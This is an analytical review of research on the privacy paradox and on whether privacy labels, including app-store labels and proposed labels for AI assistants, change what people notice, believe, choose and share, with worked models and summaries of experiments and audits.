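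Another 29% gave up a dollar to choose the public voucher immediately, perhaps just to be finished with the decision. Every voucher arrived a week after the email with the details, so nobody faced an immediate reward and the experiment had little chance of detecting temptation. It is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism dominates.

If people fail to act mainly because they lack information, labels should work, and should work best where people's beliefs are furthest from the truth. App-store labels provide a natural test because large numbers of shoppers can see them. A label supplies only part of the missing information, though. It can state that a company keeps conversations for 30 days, but not how likely one is to leak or what would happen next, so readers have to infer the odds of a leak from the retention period.

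Evidence also suggests that knowing about privacy risks is not enough to change what people do. Solove describes a 2019 study by Susanne Barth and colleagues in which participants with technical backgrounds, who understood the risks better than most people, were still unwilling to pay for privacy.

### A deliberate trade-off

Perhaps those participants understood the risks and thought them worth taking. The privacy calculus is the theory that people share data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, so in this view there is no paradox in sharing data despite privacy concerns. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) trace the economic version to writers such as Richard Posner and George Stigler, who assumed around 1980 that people rationally conceal and reveal as much as suits them.

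Some of the best support comes from a study by Yannic Meier and colleagues, reviewed by Wang and colleagues, that followed Germans deciding whether to use a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Privacy concern and expected benefits each had less influence on whether a person used the app when the other was high, as one would expect if people were weighing the two against each other.

A small model shows what the theory implies for labels. Suppose 1,000 users of an AI assistant are deciding whether to type in a sensitive detail. The benefits they expect are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each would lose 20, on the same scale, if the detail ended up in the wrong hands, and each believes this will happen with probability p. A user shares if her benefit is greater than her expected loss, 20p, so 1,000 × (1 − 2p) users share, as long as p is no more than 0.5.

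If users believe that p is 0.05, the expected loss is 1 and 900 of them share. Suppose a label describing the company's practices leads them to conclude that p is 0.10. The expected loss doubles to 2, but 800 still share. The label changes the behaviour of only one user in ten, those whose expected benefit is between 1 and 2. The others either were already not sharing or expect enough benefit to keep sharing.

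The result changes with who reads the label and what they believed before.

| Belief before the label | Who reads it | Sharing before | Sharing after | Users who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All think p is 0.05 | Everyone | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| All think p is 0.05 | One in ten | 900 | 890 | 10 |
| All think p is 0.15 | Everyone | 700 | 800 | 100 |
| Half think 0.05, half think 0.15 | Everyone | 800 | 800 | 100 |

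If only one user in ten reads the label, the effect shrinks to 10 people in 1,000, which a small experiment would not detect. If users had overestimated the danger, the same label leads more of them to share. If half had underestimated the danger and half had overestimated it, 50 people stop sharing and 50 start, so the total does not change. A researcher who counted only the total would report that the label had no effect, even though it had corrected a mistaken belief in every user.

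The model's least realistic assumption is probably that benefits are evenly spread, because this guarantees that some people are always close to indifferent. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, measured how many people were close to indifferent in a real decision. He asked 111 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, how much they would have to be paid to let a survey-taker see their public Facebook profile and email address. About 31% accepted the lowest offer, 50 cents, and 42% refused even $5. Raising the offer from $1 to $2 would have persuaded only about 5% more. If users of assistants are similarly divided between ready sharers and firm refusers, a label that slightly changes the expected harm from sharing will change even fewer of their decisions than the model suggests.

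The theory is worse at explaining choices in which privacy is free. In a German experiment that Solove describes, shoppers could buy the same DVD from two stores. One charged a euro less but asked for their monthly income and full date of birth, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, which fits the theory if keeping their income private was worth less than a euro to them. But *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* notes that when the prices were equal, shoppers showed no preference between the stores. If the theory were right, anyone who minded even slightly should have picked the store that asked for less. Either these shoppers didn't mind revealing their income, or they weren't weighing what they gave up.

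### Bias, framing and inertia

Another possibility is that people don't place a fixed value on their privacy, and that their choices depend on how the options are presented. Acquisti and colleagues tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where they offered 349 women a gift card for completing a survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some women received the $10 card and others the $12 card, and each could swap hers for the other kind.

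Of the women who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it. Of those who started with the identified card, only 10% gave up the extra $2 to become anonymous. Both groups had read the same facts about the same two cards, and they could swap by dropping their card into one bin and taking the other card from the bin beside it. The women were paying attention, since 96% of a further group chose an anonymous $12 card over an identified $10 card. Two more groups chose without first being given a card, and 42% took the anonymous card when it was described first, compared with 27% when it was described second. That difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

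Users of an AI assistant with an opt-out default are in a similar position to the women with the $12 card, because they have to give something up to protect their data, even if it is only a minute of their time. Nine in ten of those women kept the identified card after reading a plain description of what it did. If users of assistants behave the same way, most will keep the default, and adding a label without changing the default will have little effect.

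It can be difficult even to get people to look at privacy information. In another part of his experiment, Svirsky offered workers a 50-cent bonus for access to their Facebook profile. When the screen showed which option meant "high privacy" and which meant "low privacy", 67% turned down the money. A second group had to click a button to see those descriptions. The click was free and the descriptions appeared instantly, but 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private.

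About a third of the workers would have taken the money anyway, so they had no reason to click. Another quarter or so took the money but would probably have refused it if the words had already been on the screen. Svirsky thinks they preferred not to know, but they may just not have bothered to click. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

Svirsky happened to run an early round of the experiment a few weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy was found to have harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. He ran it again at the height of the scandal and once more about 40 days later. When the privacy terms were in plain view, 66%, 64% and 63% of workers refused the money, so the scandal hardly changed how much they valued their profiles. But hiding the terms lowered the refusal rate by 26 percentage points before the scandal,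 by 9 during it and by 17 afterwards. The news seems to have made more people look at the terms for a while. This result is less certain than the main one, because the change during the scandal is no longer statistically significant if Svirsky leaves out workers who failed a simple comprehension question.

Svirsky is pessimistic about disclosure because many people avoided a notice only two words long. But in his study, the same notice had a large effect when people couldn't avoid seeing it.

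Present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later costs, would weaken a label in another way. If the users in the model give a future loss only a fifth of its proper weight, a label that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the expected loss they feel from 0.2 to 0.4. The number who share then falls from 980 to 960, so the label changes the behaviour of 20 users instead of 100, even though every user has read and believed it. A different default would help, and a just-in-time notice that makes the loss feel closer might too, but more detail on the label wouldn't.

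### Resignation

Some people know what companies do with their data and dislike it, but don't act because they think it won't make a difference. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting together as well as alone.

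In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper offered resignation as an alternative to the privacy calculus. They summarized their survey as showing that more than half of Americans did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. People who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for theirs. If ignorance were the main reason for sharing, they should have been less likely to accept it. The finding fits resignation, though it would also fit a well-informed calculation that the discount was worth having.

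In the model, the cost of sharing is 20 times the difference between the probability of harm if the user shares and the probability if she doesn't, rather than 20 × p. A resigned user thinks these probabilities are the same, because the company, or some other company, will get the information anyway. For her the difference is zero, so she shares whenever there is any benefit. A label that persuades her that the danger is twice as great raises both probabilities but leaves the difference at zero. To change her behaviour, the label would have to convince her that she can do something to lower the risk.

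Tests of this have produced conflicting results. Wang and colleagues expected concern to have less influence on people who were cynical about privacy. They cite a 2024 study in which, among less cynical people, those who felt more vulnerable did more to protect themselves, while among more cynical people they did less. But in Wang and colleagues' own survey, concern and protective behaviour were slightly more closely related among cynical people.

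But their questions may not have measured resignation. They asked people to agree or disagree with statements such as "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online", and someone could agree because she feels helpless, doesn't care or thinks she is already safe. People who scored high on this scale were also *more* confident that they could protect their privacy, which would be surprising if they felt helpless.

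Wang and colleagues also cite research that separates confidence in one's own ability from belief that protective measures work. In a study by Sophie Boerman and colleagues, people who thought the measures were effective were more likely to take them, whereas confidence in their own skills made no such difference. This finding comes closer to supporting the resignation account, because people can know how to change a privacy setting and still leave it alone if they doubt it does anything.

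The resignation explanation predicts that labels will fail unless they come with a usable alternative, such as a setting people trust or a rival service that has better privacy and is good enough in other ways. Without one, a label full of bad news might even deepen people's resignation.

Another reason Solove considers resignation rational is that nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations do with their data. This argument is weaker for AI assistants, because most people probably use only a few, and managing the settings on a few products is tedious but possible.

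### Mismeasurement

The mismatched questions that Peng and colleagues found suggest that the gap might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Anyone persuaded by this might conclude that labels will work, since people act on their concerns when researchers measure properly.

Even if better questionnaires showed that worried users share much less than relaxed ones, it wouldn't follow that labels will change what users do, just as a weak relation doesn't show that labels will fail. The relation might be strong because everyone already knows the facts, in which case a label would add nothing. How well a survey question matches a behaviour has no bearing on whether people are misinformed, are close to indifferent or think that acting would help.

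Solove calls the privacy paradox a myth and Cofone calls it a misnomer, but they disagree about whether information will help, because they hold different views about what prevents people from protecting their privacy. Cofone recommends more transparency, clearer privacy policies, and a right to have data deleted when new risks come to light. Solove thinks that even perfectly rational people would fail to manage their privacy well, and wants the law to regulate how companies use and transfer data instead of giving individuals more decisions to make.

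### Where the predictions come apart

The explanations also differ in what they imply for each of the three behaviours a label might change.

| Explanation | Choosing a service | Changing settings | Deciding what to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | People move towards services whose practices are better than they had assumed | More people opt out once they learn that training is on | People share less if the facts are worse than they thought, and more if they are better |
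| Privacy calculus | Only people who rate two services almost equally will switch | Anyone who minds training even slightly opts out, because it costs so little | People leave out details that add little to the answer and keep the useful ones |
| Bias, framing and inertia | The first or preinstalled service wins, whatever its label | Most people keep the default, whichever it is | A notice at the moment of sending works better than a label at sign-up |
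| Resignation | People switch only if they believe a rival is really different | People opt out only if they believe the switch works | People may hold back, because this doesn't depend on trusting the company |
| Mismeasurement | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

Settings are the hardest test for the privacy calculus. Opting out of training takes about a minute, so a user who weighs the pros and cons should do it as soon as she learns how, unless she cares too little to spend the minute. If a clear label shows people where the switch is, and those who say they strongly object to training still leave it turned on, a rational trade-off doesn't convincingly explain their behavior. They may distrust the switch, or they may intend to use it later and never do. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the default for a random half of users and asking everyone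 whether they believe the switch works. People who are merely slow to act would mostly keep whichever setting they were given, but would say the switch works.

What people type can help distinguish resignation from inertia. A user who thinks the training switch has no effect can still leave the name of her drug out of a message, because that doesn't require the company's cooperation. If she never changes her settings but does censor her messages, she cares about privacy and isn't acting purely out of habit.

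Missing information is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can ask people what they think a company does before showing them the label. They can then check whether people who were wrong change their behaviour more than people who were right, and whether the change is in the direction of the correction. Without that question, an average effect of zero could mean that nobody learned anything, that nobody cared, or that opposite changes by people who had been too worried and people who had not been worried enough cancelled out.

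Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. To change what a user does, a label has to get her attention and tell her something she didn't know. That information then has to matter enough to change her decision, and she has to believe that acting on it will help. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all users get past each of these four obstacles and that the obstacles are independent. Only one user in sixteen would then change what she does. Removing any one obstacle would double that share, but we can't tell from the overall figure which one would be easiest to remove.

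## Whether people notice, understand and believe privacy labels

A label can't inform users unless they notice, understand and believe it. Researchers tend to test these conditions separately. For example, they show people a label and ask what it means, which doesn't measure how many would have found the label on their own.

### Noticing

Few people open the legal documents that labels are meant to summarise. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review for the UK government, describes a study that recorded American households' browsing. They opened the licence agreement in 63 of 131,729 visits to software retailers' websites, or about one visit in 2,000. In an experiment with mock websites, 9.4% of people opened the terms and conditions, and 19.8% did when shown a message that the terms would take less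 than five minutes to read.

App-store labels are much shorter, and they appear on the page where people download the app. Apple made them compulsory in December 2020 and Google in July 2022 (Lin, Juneja and colleagues, 2023, *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*). Early in 2022, Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users who had downloaded an app in the previous month (*How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, 2022). Most didn't know the labels existed. A few said they had read one, though one of these was probably thinking of something else. The labels are some way down each app's page, and one woman said, "Don't think I go all the way down there."

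Moving the labels up the page would solve only part of the problem. Most of the interviewees already knew which app they wanted when they opened the store, because they had a recommendation from a friend, an article or an advertisement. Someone who goes to the store to get ChatGPT has also already chosen an assistant, and people who use it in a web browser never see the store page.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to notice and remember a label if they saw it after downloading an app than if it appeared only in the store. A label shown after download comes too late to affect which assistant someone chooses, but it could still affect their settings or what they type.

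Most research on Google's label, the Data Safety section, covers what happens once people are reading it. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025) had 190 people use a replica of the store. Participants found Data Safety the most intuitive source of information and the privacy policy the most informative. But on-screen instructions led every participant to both, so the experiment doesn't show how many shoppers would have looked at either without prompting. The researchers had also cut the policies down to the relevant passages (the dating app Bumble's full policy is 8,000 words), which probably improved the policies' ratings.

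### Understanding

The idea of a privacy label is older than app stores. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on a standard format that let computers read websites' privacy policies. She then worked with Patrick Kelley and other colleagues on a "nutrition label" for people to read. In their early studies, readers found information faster and more accurately with the label than with an ordinary policy. The team later designed a version for phone apps and tested it in a modified app store, where participants often considered it when choosing what to download.

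Other designs have also improved understanding. The Behavioural Insights Team describes the Danish consumer authority's test of a summary box for online shops. People who saw the box correctly answered an average of 4.67 out of five questions about the terms, compared with 3.44 for people who saw the shops' existing pages. Designers can cut too much, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which extremely short notices did not make readers more aware of a company's practices.

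Cranor wrote in Communications of the ACM that she was excited to hear that Apple and Google would adopt labels, but disappointed when she saw them. Apple's label sorts data into up to three boxes: data that companies use to track the user, data linked to the user, and data not linked to the user. Apple defines tracking as combining a user's data with data from other companies for targeted advertising, or sharing it with data brokers. One interviewee thought it meant "tracking me like where I go". Another thought it meant recording her habits, and when the interviewer told her that it included sharing data, she said she was thinking of deleting the app.

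The term "linked" also confused people. Apple uses it for data connected to a user's identity, but one interviewee, a neuroscientist, assumed that linked data stayed with the company that collected it. All 24 interviewees misunderstood or were unsure about at least one term. Only a few noticed that they could tap through to Apple's definitions, and even fewer did so. About half also assumed that the label covered everything an app collects, although Apple lets developers leave out some kinds of data.

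Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *I would not install an app with this label*, found the same confusion in an online survey of 1,505 people. One participant, shown a label about diagnostic data used for tracking, objected to the app "tracking what sites I visit". Yet for each of Apple's three boxes, 71% to 73% of participants were at least somewhat confident that they knew what the label meant. Confidence is a poor measure of understanding, because people who wrongly think that tracking means following their location may be confident too.

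A label for AI assistants would have the same problem with words such as "training" and "retention". Companies use these words in a technical sense, and readers won't look up a word they think they already know.

### An experiment in which simpler notices failed

The best-known evidence against simplifying privacy notices comes from *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), by Omri Ben-Shahar, the law professor who doubted the need for privacy regulation, and his colleague Adam Chilton. They had a market research firm ask 1,484 people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases.

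In an experiment described in University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed respondents one of six versions of a privacy notice, while a control group saw a blank screen. Every version stated the same alarming policy, that the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and make little effort to keep them secure. The versions differed in how closely they followed official drafting advice, such as using clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested a warning box that listed only the five terms people would least expect.

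None of this changed how much people revealed. Those who saw the warning box shared about as much sensitive information as those who saw an ordinary policy. Simplification also had little or no effect on what rights people thought they had. Respondents said they were satisfied with the policy, even those in the control group, who hadn't seen one.

The result for understanding was slightly better. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, people who saw the warning box correctly answered an average of 1.53 out of five questions about the policy, while the other groups averaged less than one. According to an earlier abstract, reproduced by the consumer group Public Citizen in *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*, no technique helped to inform respondents. The wording in the published abstract is the more cautious "little or no effect".

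Ben-Shahar was less cautious in his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency* (2017), where he said that consumers' behaviour did not change "no matter how simple and conspicuous the warning". But people who saw the box got about 69% of the answers wrong. Most of them had not taken in what it said, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had. It is good evidence that a short, plain notice can fail to inform people, but much weaker evidence that informed people don't change their behaviour.

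Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that compulsory disclosure fails. He and Chilton worried that readers would distrust results that agreed with it, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. The abstract, which a law blog published as *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), listed the possible effects as "[no/a limited/a substantial]". Circulating the draft early makes it hard to suspect them of changing their question to suit the answer, but it doesn't protect against a design that was unlikely to find an effect.

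There are several reasons to doubt such a design. People who answer online surveys for a market research firm are used to questions from strangers and may have learned to click past the opening text. They probably didn't expect a health survey to harm them, whatever the notice said. They also couldn't switch to a rival service, as a user who dislikes an AI assistant's label can. They could only answer the questions, lie or withhold an answer.

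An older laboratory experiment, also in the Behavioural Insights Team's review, let its 222 participants cancel the installation of fictional programs bundled with advertising software. Of those who had access only to a long licence agreement, 17% cancelled, compared with 56% of those who saw a short summary first.

### An experiment in which warnings worked

Epstein and Zankich (2022), in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, also asked embarrassing questions online, but found that some warnings made people reveal less. They asked Mechanical Turk workers, mostly from the United States and India, whether they had done any of 25 illegal, immoral or controversial things in the past three years, such as driving recklessly or smoking marijuana.

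The researchers analysed five randomly assigned groups of 300 people. One group saw no warning. Two saw the common website notice that by using the site they agreed to its terms of service. The other two saw a strong warning that the researchers would store their answers with identifying information, such as their IP address, and might share them with companies or government agencies. One group in each pair also had to click to confirm that they had read and agreed to the terms.

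| What participants saw | Average admissions out of 25 | Left before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10.80 | 0.7% |
| Terms-of-service sentence | 10.08 | 1.0% |
| Terms-of-service sentence and required click | 8.05 | 7.0% |
| Strong warning | 8.43 | 2.9% |
| Strong warning and required click | 8.20 | 9.5% |

The strong warning reduced admissions by about a fifth. The terms-of-service sentence had no statistically significant effect by itself, although average admissions were slightly lower. Epstein and Zankich conclude that the click made both warnings more effective, but nearly all of its effect was on the weak warning. Adding a click to the strong warning reduced average admissions by only 0.23.

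Dropouts can't explain the whole result. More people left when they had to click, which could have distorted the comparison if those people had the most to admit. But even if everyone who left the group with the strong warning and the click had stayed and admitted to all 25 things, that group's average would have been about 9.8, still a full point below the group with no warning.

The experiment shows that warnings can reduce sharing, but it probably exaggerates how much they would reduce it for an ordinary set of questions. The researchers started with 100 questions and kept the 25 on which warnings made the most difference in pilot tests. With the full list, they had sometimes found no effect, which they attributed to people dropping out.

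The click also raises doubts about whether information made people disclose less. People who had to click on the terms-of-service sentence admitted to a quarter fewer things than people who saw no warning. But the sentence didn't say what would happen to their answers, and only 88 of the 1,200 people who could have opened the terms did so. More likely, the click made people pay attention, or made the survey feel like a legal commitment.

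Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Epstein and Zankich put their warning directly above the questions, where people could see it as they answered. It mentioned IP addresses and government agencies, and the people reading it were about to admit to breaking the law. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents thought they were helping medical research, which gave them a reason to be honest.

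The comparison groups also differed. Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues found in *Now that you mention it* (2017) that just raising the subject of privacy made people share less, even when the message was reassuring. Epstein and Zankich compared people who saw a warning with people who saw nothing, so their results include any such effect. Ben-Shahar and Chilton mainly compared one privacy notice with another, which would cancel it out. With so many differences at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

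The wider literature is also divided. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a systematic review, covers 41 papers on how the presentation of information affects sharing. Several found that warnings reduced sharing, but the overall results were mixed. Most experiments also show people a warning only once, whereas *When information security depends on font size* reports that people respond less to security warnings as they see more of them, and that this can carry over to new warnings that look similar. Someone who opens an assistant ten times a day would probably pay less attention to its notices over time.

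### Believing

A reader who understands a label may still not believe it, or may believe it for the wrong reason. App developers fill in Apple's privacy labels themselves, and each one has a note at the top saying that Apple hasn't verified it. Yet between 55% and 70% of the iPhone users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that Apple had checked the information. A similar share trusted the labels, some of them because they trusted Apple. The sceptics included a woman who noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle had listed customers' names and email addresses as data "not linked to you".

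People's existing beliefs about companies can also outweigh the text in front of them. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Some extracts were vague, and others explicitly described practices such as the automated analysis of emails. Participants seem to have read them closely, but the wording did not measurably affect whether they thought users had agreed to these practices. Many found the practices highly intrusive but assumed they had consented to them anyway.

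Audits suggest that readers should be sceptical of app-store labels. The simplest audits compare an app's label with its privacy policy. Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, found discrepancies in nearly 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. In one case, the labels of three card games listed only device identifiers, while their shared policy also mentioned GPS location and user accounts.

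*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) made the same comparison for 6,051 Android apps. The label and the policy disagreed on about a third of the individual disclosures, mostly because the label omitted something that was in the policy. Over 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch, but this figure is less informative than the first because it could be inflated by errors from the language model used to read the policies. The study compared 28 items for each app, so a model that judged each item correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would still make at least one mistake for about 76% of apps.

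A mismatch doesn't show which document is wrong, either. Lawyers often write policies to cover things a company might do, and nearly two-thirds of the games that Silva and colleagues studied shared a policy with another game. Examining the app itself reveals more. Silva and colleagues searched the games' code for functions that could access sensitive data. The privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of this potential access and the labels only 36.4%. Such code may never run, but other researchers have observed what apps do in use. Silva and colleagues cite a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their practices in the Data Safety section. Cranor cites a study of Apple's German App Store in which at least 16% of apps sent data to third parties without mentioning it on their labels.

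Some of these developers made honest mistakes. Cranor and her colleagues watched 12 of them fill in Apple's label for their own apps. Many left out data collected by other companies' code in their apps, because they didn't know what that code collected.

A false privacy label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 out of 100 health apps send users' symptoms to advertisers. Without labels, a careful woman can't tell which ones do, so she doesn't type her symptoms into any of them. Then every app gets a label. The 40 apps that collect no data are labelled "Data Not Collected", but so are ten of the 60 that send symptoms to advertisers. She reads the labels, understands them correctly and starts typing her symptoms into apps with that label, one in five of which sends them to advertisers. An equally cautious neighbour who never looks at labels still doesn't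 type her symptoms into any app, so the false labels don't harm her.

The labels have also given the careful woman 40 apps that she can safely use, so she may be better off overall. But she would have been safer if the ten apps with false labels had had no label. "Data Not Collected" is also especially likely to mislead people when it is false. Of the 43 label entries that Balash and colleagues tested, it was the only one that consistently made people see less risk and become more willing to install an app. 96% of participants were at least somewhat confident that they understood it.

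Labels for AI assistants would be harder to check than labels for phone apps. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) say that large-scale analysis of apps' privacy properties is difficult for independent researchers, and they were studying software that runs on phones, where outsiders can at least inspect the code and record what it sends. With an assistant, users already know that the text of a conversation leaves the phone. The label's most important rows, on training, retention and human review, would describe what the company does with that text on its own servers. Users would have to trust those rows unless a regulator or an independent auditor could inspect the company's systems.

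## Whether labels change which app or service people choose

Someone who notices, understands and believes a privacy label may still download the app they already had in mind. Researchers have studied whether privacy information changes people's choices both in laboratories, where they can put it beside every option, and in Apple's App Store, where the label is well down the page.

### Privacy ratings beside search results

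Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, asked people in Pittsburgh to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real online shops with their own credit cards. Each item cost about $15. The researchers paid participants $45 and let them keep whatever they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money.

Participants found the shops through Privacy Finder, a search engine that automatically read shops' privacy policies and rated them with up to four green boxes. The cheapest shop came first and had no rating, and the shops below it had better ratings and higher prices. Buying from the best-rated shop added 3% to 5% to the price of the batteries and 7% to 10% to the price of the sex toy. One group saw the ratings, while a control group saw the same results without them. Another group saw the green boxes but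 was told they rated each shop's accessibility to people with impaired sight. This group bought much as the control group did, so the boxes alone didn't attract buyers.

INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), the publisher's announcement of the journal version, gives the share of people who bought from a top-rated shop. The average prices come from the paper's 2007 version.

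| Purchase | Chose a top-rated shop, no ratings shown | Chose a top-rated shop, ratings shown | Average price, no ratings shown | Average price, ratings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 5.6% | 47.4% | $14.64 | $15.23 |
| Sex toy | 0% | 33.3% | $15.26 | $15.88 |

The groups were small, and 47.4% is probably nine people out of 19. Such a big difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

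The experiment is a good test of the argument that people who do nothing about privacy won't respond to information about it. Tsai and colleagues screened out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping, so every participant was at least somewhat worried. Yet 83% of those who saw no ratings bought their batteries from the cheapest shop. The ratings made a large difference, although anyone who studied only the group without them would have reported a privacy paradox and might have predicted no effect.

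A label on an AI assistant would rarely have such favourable conditions. The researchers picked shops that participants didn't know, so that reputation and habit couldn't influence their choices. A printed sheet beside the computer explained the green boxes. The boxes also showed which shop was better, whereas a label that lists facts leaves readers to work that out.

Fewer people chose the top-rated shop for the sex toy than for the batteries, although you might expect the ratings to matter more for the sex toy if people were weighing privacy against price. However, privacy also cost more for the sex toy. Nine others refused to buy it or left the study because of it, and they may have been the people who minded most.

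Egelman, Tsai and Cranor (2009) ran another laboratory study, varying when and where the ratings appeared. Timing significantly affected how much extra people would pay for privacy, but it mattered less for people who looked at several websites. This may be because they saw several ratings before choosing a shop, no matter when each rating appeared. In this study, participants were more attentive to the ratings when buying something sensitive.

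Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, tested the phone version of their "nutrition label" with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online. The label appeared while people were still choosing an app. At the time, Android showed them what an app could access only after they had selected it. The label helped people choose apps that asked for fewer permissions, according to a summary from IGERT, a US graduate research programme.

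Taking part in a privacy study can affect how people choose. Rajivan (2016) had 480 people pick apps in a simulated Android store, and those who had been thinking about privacy beforehand took about 20 seconds longer. Tsai and colleagues guarded against this by renaming their search engine "Finder" and telling participants that the study was testing how easy it was to use.

Experiments that put options side by side probably show the largest effect that privacy information could have on people's choices. Egelman (2012) described as "an upper bound" a survey that asked 483 Americans which of several apps, with different prices and permissions, they would be most willing to buy. Balash and colleagues gave a similar warning about their survey of iPhone labels. About three-quarters of the people who saw an entry under "Data Used to Track You" said it would make them less willing to install the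 app, but they did not have to give up an app when they answered.

### What happened when Apple introduced labels

Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020, so researchers can test how they affect ordinary shoppers. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) took the 10,000 apps with the most US downloads in 2020 and kept the 7,692 that had both an iPhone and an Android version. The two versions of an app offer much the same service and probably collect similar data, but only the iPhone version had a label at first, because Google introduced its labels later. Apps got their labels on different dates, since Apple required one only when a developer next updated the app.

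The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the change in an app's weekly iPhone downloads after its label appeared with the change in its Android downloads over the same weeks. Among apps that published a label, iPhone downloads fell by 14% relative to Android downloads. Revenue from subscriptions and purchases inside the app fell by 15%. Bian and colleagues reported the same figures in a 2024 version of the paper. Both figures are approximations from a model of the logarithm of downloads and revenue, and the exact conversions are about 13% and 14%. The margin of error for the fall in downloads runs from roughly 6% to 19%.

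These falls are relative to Android downloads. After an app's label date, its downloads rose on both platforms, by more than a fifth on Android and about 7% on iPhone, allowing for trends and for changes that affected every app in a given week. The label caused this gap only if nothing else held back the iPhone versions or helped the Android ones.

The differences between apps suggest that people were reacting to what the labels disclosed. Relative revenue fell by about 20% for apps that track users and about 9% for apps that don't, a difference the researchers report as 2.2 times. Downloads of apps that don't track users had no statistically significant fall. Apps that collected more data for advertising, analytics or personalisation lost more downloads, but apps that collected more data to function did not.

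Huan Tang, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that this behaviour is "not a paradox at all", because people don't know what companies collect. A comparison of countries gives her some support, because downloads fell further where people agreed more strongly that they worried about how companies use their data. But countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers weighted them by population, so a few large ones largely determine the result. An app's download totals also can't show whether the people who turned it down were the ones who worried about privacy.

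The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with how few people seem to notice the labels. If labels alone cut downloads by 13%, at least 13 of every 100 people who would have downloaded an app must have learned what was on its label and decided against it. If a quarter of shoppers read the label, more than half of those readers must have decided against the app. Yet most of the iPhone users Zhang and colleagues interviewed didn't know about the labels. Two dozen interviews can't rule out a reaction on that scale, but they are a reason to look for other causes of the drop.

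### A much smaller effect in the top charts

In *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, Garg and Telang (2022) studied the same policy and found a far smaller effect. They followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 App Store categories from November 2020 to June 2021, using category rank to represent demand. Among free apps, labels that listed tracking were associated with a rank about 0.5% worse, which is a fifth of a place for an app ranked 40th. Paid apps showed no significant change.

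This can be compared with the other study by assuming that downloads are inversely proportional to rank, so that an app in 80th place gets half as many as one in 40th. An app in 40th place that lost 13% of its downloads would then fall to 46th.

Part of the difference arises because ranks only compare apps with each other. Thousands of apps got labels within a few weeks, and if labels had cut every app's downloads by 13%, their ranks would have stayed the same. Bian and colleagues could detect a fall across the whole store because they compared it with Android.

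The studies also covered different apps and periods. Garg and Telang's main results cover about 30 days around each label's appearance, whereas the gap Bian and colleagues measured kept widening for months. Apps in a top-100 chart are all popular, at least within their category, and Bian and colleagues found smaller falls among popular apps.

Garg and Telang had no Android comparison, so anything that makes apps slip down the charts over time would look like an effect of labels. This may have affected their results. Rank worsened by 0.49% when a label had an entry for data used to track people, and by 0.46% when it had one for data not linked to them. If shoppers were reading the labels, rank should have worsened more with tracking. Results for individual categories were mixed. Free strategy games with a tracking entry slipped by 3.7%, for example, while free sports apps with one climbed.

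### Other changes on iPhones

Another change in this period was also confined to iPhones. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The economist Jin (2023), commenting on the study by Bian and colleagues in *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, asked how much of the apparent effect of labels came from this prompt.

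The data run until August 2021, so the prompt was in force for almost half the period after the labels arrived. It probably also most affected apps that track users, because many of them rely on targeted advertising to find new customers. If their advertisements work less well on iPhones, these apps lose iPhone downloads even when nobody reads a label.

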